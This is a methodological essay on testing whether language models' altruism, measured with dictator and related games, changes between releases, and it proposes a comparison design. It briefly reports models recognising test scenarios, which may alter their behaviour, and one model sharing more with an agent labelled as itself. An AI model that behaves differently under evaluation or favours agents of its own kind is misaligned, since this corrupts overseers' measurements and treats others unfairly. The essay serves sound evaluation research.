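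Taking the older model's score from an earlier publication adds further uncertainty because the two models were tested at different times. Torres-Carballo and colleagues used Brookins and DeBacker's results for the older snapshot, and Zúñiga Bolívar used those of Willis and colleagues. Neither ran the old and new models side by side, so differences in software, or changes to a model under the same name, could have contributed to the result. Zúñiga Bolívar considered rerunning Claude 3.5 Sonnet to settle whether the newer model copes better with random errors. He decided against it because he would have been adding an experiment after seeing which result was uncertain. Planning from the start to rerun both predecessors would have avoided that problem.

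Phelps and Russell avoided most of these difficulties by running identical prompts on all three snapshots, with repetitions and many incidental variations. This design would also work for newer families, and it would require few resources for a dictator game. Ten neutral wordings with 50 runs each would produce 500 short answers per model, as many as Torres-Carballo and colleagues collected with a single wording.

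## Whether a changed score means a changed disposition

Suppose that one release gives 46 percent in the dictator game and the next gives 30 percent, and that the researcher has used enough runs and wordings to exclude noise. At least three explanations remain:

- The new release cares less about the other player, meaning that it puts less weight on that player's payoff.
- It recognises a textbook game and, in some runs, states the equilibrium, which is the choice game theory predicts for a player who wants only money. In the dictator game, that choice is to give nothing.
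- It reads "you" as the user whose money it is handling, and it is careful with that money.

The score is 30 percent in all three cases, but only the first is a loss of altruism.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance across two releases if it measures the same thing in the same way in both. Two releases with the same disposition should then produce the same distribution of scores. A simple model of a score is

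score = a + b × disposition + error

Here a is the part of the score that does not depend on the disposition, and b is how strongly the score responds to it. If a and b are the same for both releases, a lower average means a weaker disposition. If a is lower for the new release, perhaps because that release treats the money as the user's, the score can fall even if the disposition has not changed.

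Other versions of the game can help distinguish these cases. The figures below are invented and show the average percentage given. The masked version presents the same payoffs in an everyday story.

| Version of the game | Old release | New release if it cares less | New release if it states the equilibrium | New release if it guards the user's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
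| Plain, money declared the model's own | 46 | 30 | 30 | 46 |
| Masked, money declared the model's own | 40 | 26 | 40 | 40 |

Psychologists test invariance by giving several questions to many people in each group and checking whether a and b are equal across groups for each question. A release is only one subject, so researchers can't apply this method directly to two releases. Questionnaires also seem unlikely to pass such a test. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models' descriptions of themselves failed invariance tests.

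### Internal features that drive giving

With an open model, researchers can look for the internal activity behind a gift, as Zhang and colleagues did for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using sparse autoencoders. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites that list as a combination of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable idea.

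The researchers compared the features under the "generous" and "selfish" prompts, and repeated the comparison with eight variants of the pair. They kept only features that differed in the same direction in all nine pairs, and selected the 2,048 with the largest differences. They then grouped these features by the kind of benchmark question that activated them most. One group of 327 was more active on quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive, and another of 328 on problems with several steps, such as school mathematics.

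To test whether the features affect giving, they kept the "generous" prompt and overwrote the features' activity with the values recorded under the "selfish" prompt. Overwriting the multi-step group lowered average giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Overwriting the quick-judgment group lowered it by 1.0 point, and overwriting an equally large random set of unclassified features lowered it by 0.6 points.

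They also combined the differences into a single direction and tested it on the model's activity under a neutral prompt. Adding the direction moved gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. It also changed the model's choices in other games. In the trust game, the average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of the endowment when they added the direction and fell to 2.8 percent when they subtracted it.

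This is the best evidence so far that something more general than a memorised answer to one game can drive a model's giving, although it comes from one small model. It is less clear that the direction represents altruism. Adding it also raised the lowest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game, which fits a preference for equal splits better than altruism. Rejecting an offer costs both players money, so a player who simply valued the other's payoff would have no reason to become more demanding.

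The direction may also reflect following an instruction to be generous, because Zhang and colleagues derived it from prompts that assigned a character. Or it may favour larger numbers, since the generous or fair answer was the larger number in all these games. As a control, they applied it to three arithmetic puzzles and found negligible changes. But each puzzle has one correct answer, which the model may give too confidently for a small intervention to change. Asking how much the dictator keeps would be a stronger control, because the generous answer is then the smaller number.

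If both releases are open, researchers could check whether the same kinds of features drive giving in each. They would probably need a new autoencoder for each release, and they can't use the method on a closed model.

### Reasoning lowers giving

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models that reason before they answer with models that don't. Each model played each game 100 times. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player keeps 100 points or gives them to a partner, who receives double. In their public-goods game, four players each keep 100 points or put them in a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. In each cell below, the first figure is for the model without reasoning and the second for the model with it.

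| Models compared | Mean giving share as dictator | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public-goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 49.6%, 42.0% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47.3%, 29.7% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8%, 27.6% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41.0%, 32.1% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

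Giving fell in all four comparisons, but only the last used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both times. The models in the other three may differ in training as well as in reasoning. Switching on reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered giving by 8.9 points, about eight standard errors. A researcher who tested an old release with reasoning off and its successor with reasoning on could therefore find a drop of this size even if the two models were identical.

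GPT-4o also cooperated less when Li and Shirado made it reason through the prompt. In the public-goods game, its cooperation rate fell from 96 percent with no reasoning steps to 33 percent with fifteen. The content of the steps, which GPT-4o wrote, may have contributed, because the last step in the sequence that Li and Shirado describe was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. In a separate test, asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by more than half, but being asked again may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong.

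Whether such a drop counts as a changed disposition depends on whether the claim is about the chatbot or the model's weights. If a provider switches on reasoning by default, its chatbot gives less in the game. But the weights may be the same as before, and the old score may return when the user switches reasoning off.

The averages also hide different patterns of giving. The o1 model gave nothing in 16 of its 100 runs. If it gave half in the other 84, its mean would be 42.0 percent and its standard deviation 18.3 points, which match the published figures exactly. Its score therefore fell because it kept everything in about one run in six, rather than giving slightly less each time. This fits the idea that a model sometimes states the equilibrium.

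DeepSeek-R1's answers don't fit that idea, because they had a standard deviation of only 4.2 points around a mean of 27.6 percent. The mean is close to the human average of 28 percent, so the model may have been reproducing what it had learned about people, though this is speculation. When Polachek and colleagues used a prompt that pointed out that giving little pays best, the model gave almost nothing.

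Li and Shirado interpret their results as "calculated greed", a phrase from a study of people by Rand and colleagues, who found that those who decided faster cooperated more. Some of the results fit greed poorly. A selfish player would accept any positive offer in the ultimatum game, but DeepSeek-R1's minimum acceptable offer was 21.9 percent, compared with 10.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3. In repeated public-goods games, o1 cooperated more over time when its partners were GPT-4o models, which it would not have done if it were simply playing the equilibrium.

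### Post-training and human behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used Psych-201 to test the effect of post-training. Psych-201 is a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses.

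The score for each response is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what the person did, so lower is better. If a person gives nothing, a model that assigned that choice a probability of 0.35 scores 1.05, and one that assigned it 0.01 scores 4.6.

Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew with each generation, from 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Meanwhile, the base models kept improving. The post-trained models also picked the human response less often, so their more predictable answers can't fully explain the gap.

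The result is only indirectly relevant to altruism scores, because it concerns how well a model predicts people, not how much it gives. A model that always gives half and one that gives everything or nothing with equal probability both average 50 percent, but they assign very different probabilities to a person giving nothing. The effect is also weakest for economic games, the experiments most relevant here. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives average gaps, taken from the study's chart of experiment types, of 0.06 standard deviations for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning tasks and 0.18 for experiments on language. The growth from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5 is an average over all experiments, so it may be smaller for games.

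The study suggests a way to find the source of a change between two open releases. Researchers can run the dictator game on the base model and the assistant from each release. If the base models give similar amounts but the assistants don't, the change probably arose in post-training. Researchers would still have to find out whether post-training changed the model's generosity or how it interprets the game.

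Binz and colleagues also tested whether personal details help a model predict an individual. They put information such as a participant's age, nationality and questionnaire scores before the transcript, and the predictions barely changed, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. This is a problem for testing invariance by having one model simulate hundreds of people. The simulated people may vary enough to run the test, but there is little reason to think they vary as real people do.

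### Questionnaires as a check on the game

The easiest check on a game score would be to ask the model how generous it is. Kocielnik and colleagues studied when models' self-reports predict their behaviour, using 11 models and four tasks, none of which involved giving: a risky card game, yielding to social pressure, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias.

They used two kinds of questionnaire. One measured the Big Five personality traits, and the other, based on the theory of planned behaviour, measured attitudes and intentions towards one specific action. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire variants, and calculated how closely its self-reports tracked its behaviour across those combinations.

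When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questionnaire predicted behaviour about as well as it does in people, with an average correlation of 0.40 across the card game, social pressure and honesty. The Big Five questionnaire predicted almost nothing. For implicit bias, the correlation with the specific questionnaire was −0.59, so models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them.

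A questionnaire in the same conversation is a poor check, however, because the earlier answers stay in the model's context and can pull its behaviour into line with them. In separate conversations, the link between answers and behaviour held for honesty and implicit bias but collapsed for social pressure, where the models' behaviour did not repeat from one session to the next and so no questionnaire could have predicted it. Giving might follow either pattern.

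The correlation also varied between models, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a questionnaire's correlation with actual giving changed sign like this between two releases, a researcher who relied on the questionnaire would misread the change in scores. Each correlation describes one model under different conditions, so these results don't show whether models that report more generosity give more than other models. In Contreras's comparison of 25 models, described earlier, self-ratings had almost no relation to how people judged the models' behaviour.

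Asking a model about the game is more promising than asking about its character. In separate sessions, a researcher can ask whose money the model is dividing and whether the recipient can refuse. If the old release answers that the money is its own and the new one answers that it belongs to the user, the two scores should not be compared without further tests. These answers take little effort to collect and can warn of a problem, though they don't prove how the model interprets the game when it plays.

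### Helping other models

Another possible check is whether a model that gives more in a game also gives more elsewhere. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured whether models act as if other models' welfare matters to them. It tested five models (GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings, most of them realistic work tasks.

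In the setting closest to a dictator game, the model shares a computing queue with another agent. The model needs the queue to finish its own jobs before a deadline, but the other agent can't run anything unless the model gives up some of its places. Other settings measure whether the model comforts an agent that has received abusive comments, or builds protections into an experiment on another model.

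Across all settings, Opus 4.8 showed such regard 38 percent of the time on average, and the other models 27 to 32 percent. But the models' ranking depended on the setting. Grok almost never comforted another agent yet gave up the most places in the queue, and GPT-5.5 gave up the second most despite having the lowest overall average. A researcher validating a dictator score against this study would first have to choose a setting, and that choice could determine the result.

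In a resource-sharing task run by Cassel and colleagues, Opus 4.8 shared 51 percent of the time with a GPT-5.5 agent labelled "Opus 4.8", but only 15 percent of the time with an Opus 4.8 agent labelled "GPT-5.5". This points to a problem with the dictator game's instructions, which often describe the recipient only as "another player". If an old release interprets this as a person and a new one interprets it as another AI model, their scores could differ for that reason alone. Cassel and colleagues did not run the dictator game, so their study can't yet confirm or refute any score from it.

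They are also careful to call what they measured "apparent" regard. Opus 4.8 helped more when the other agent expressed more distress and when helping cost less, as one would expect if it cared, but a general habit of responding to distress could produce the same behaviour.

### Steady scores and hidden dispositions

A fixed habit also produces reliable scores, which is the strongest reason to distrust them. In Li and Shirado's dictator game, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both gave almost exactly half on average, with standard deviations of about 4 points. But in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 runs and DeepSeek-V3 in only 3. Across all eight models in their table, average giving and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma correlate at only about 0.35, which is not distinguishable from zero in such a small sample.

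Expectations about the partner may explain part of this difference, since a fair-minded player might keep the points if it expects its partner to. Still, the dictator score alone would have suggested that the two models were equally prosocial. If a developer made a model more selfish but left its habit of answering "half" intact, the score would not change.

An erratic score also doesn't show that a model has no disposition. Noise lowers the correlation between any two measures, and psychologists correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose giving correlates at 0.30 with sharing in a work task, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. The corrected correlation is 0.30 / √(0.40 × 0.60), or about 0.61. A fairly strong tendency could therefore look weak because both tests are unreliable.

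Zhang and colleagues' results give this argument some support, because one internal direction changed the model's choices in several games. Human decisions are a precedent too, since six of them reveal a lasting tendency that one measures badly. But the correction can't show that a disposition exists, because an observed correlation of zero is still zero after correction.

A habit of answering "half" is the easier of the two problems to test for. Zhang and colleagues used versions of the dictator game in which the experimenter multiplies the gift. If the recipient gets m dollars for each dollar given, the payoffs from a sum E are equal when

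gift = E / (1 + m)

A player with 100 dollars who wants equal payoffs gives 20 when each dollar given is multiplied by 4, and 80 when it is multiplied by 0.25. A player who wants the largest total gives everything in the first case and nothing in the second. A model that gives 50 both times is probably repeating a habit or ignoring the multiplier, so its steady score in the ordinary game is weak evidence of a preference.

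### A design for comparing releases

No single test separates all these explanations, but a researcher can combine several. The table lists six elements of such a design.

| Element | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same set of wordings for every release | The models react differently to one particular wording | They react differently to something all the wordings share |
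| An open-weight anchor model, rerun on each date | The researcher's own software or scoring changed | The provider changed something |
| Old and new releases tested side by side | The old model had already drifted, or test conditions had changed | Any cause that lies in the new release |
| Contrasts as well as levels | The new release gives a stock answer whatever the situation | Its answers shifted equally in every situation |
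| Masked versions of the game | The new release recognises the textbook game | It recognises the masked versions as tests |
| A threshold for change, fixed in advance | The researcher picked out a chance difference afterwards | Any cause of a real difference |

An anchor model is a model whose weights the researcher has downloaded and keeps unchanged. Its true score can't change, so if its measured score changes by more than sampling noise, the testing caused the change. Its answers should vary, because a model that always gives half would reveal very little. Its replies also need to be scored the same way as the other models' replies. Li and Shirado, for example, used GPT-4o to extract the choice from longer replies. If a provider changed the extracting model, every score could shift, including the anchor's.

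Researchers have to test the old and new releases side by side before the provider retires the old one. They should run both with reasoning off and on where the settings allow it. If the new release gives less than the old one only when reasoning is on, the change is in what happens during reasoning. If a release doesn't let users switch reasoning off, researchers can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of other training.

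The contrasts should include friends and strangers, different multipliers, and recipients described as people or as AI models. The direction of an effect may repeat better than the level, as in the donation game described earlier. To test the third explanation from the start of this section, half of the prompts say the money is the model's, and the other half don't say whose it is. If the releases differ only when ownership is unstated, the new release probably treats the money as the user's.

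Masked versions need the most care, because Cook and colleagues' stories changed the social situation as well as the name of the game. The old release must also be tested on every masked version, so that both models are compared on the same story. Researchers should keep some masked versions unpublished, since later models may train on published ones, which makes them less useful. Models may still suspect that a new story is a test. They said so in fewer than 1 percent of Cassel and colleagues' transcripts, but the researchers still expect that this suspicion may have influenced behaviour.

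Before the first run, the researcher should name one main score, such as average giving over ten neutral wordings, and set the threshold at or above that score's smallest detectable change, which was 8 points in the earlier worked example. The researcher can claim that nothing changed only if the whole confidence interval for the difference, not just the difference itself, lies within the threshold.

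The design requires a modest number of answers. Each release gives 800, from ten wordings with ten runs each, in plain and masked form, with a friend and a stranger as recipients, and with reasoning off and on. An anchor model without reasoning adds 400 on each date. The ownership and multiplier contrasts would multiply these numbers, but the researcher can run them on just a few wordings.

The design can't distinguish a weaker disposition from training that lowers *a* by the same amount in every version of the game, because both produce the same scores. This could happen if a developer taught a model to be cautious whenever it allocates resources, regardless of who owns them or how the game is described. The new release would give less in the plain game and in every disguised version, and the differences between versions would stay the same. Researchers couldn't tell from its gifts whether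 it cared less or had learned a stricter rule. Examining internal features might help with open models, but only if researchers first find a way to identify concern for the recipient that doesn't depend on telling the model to be generous.
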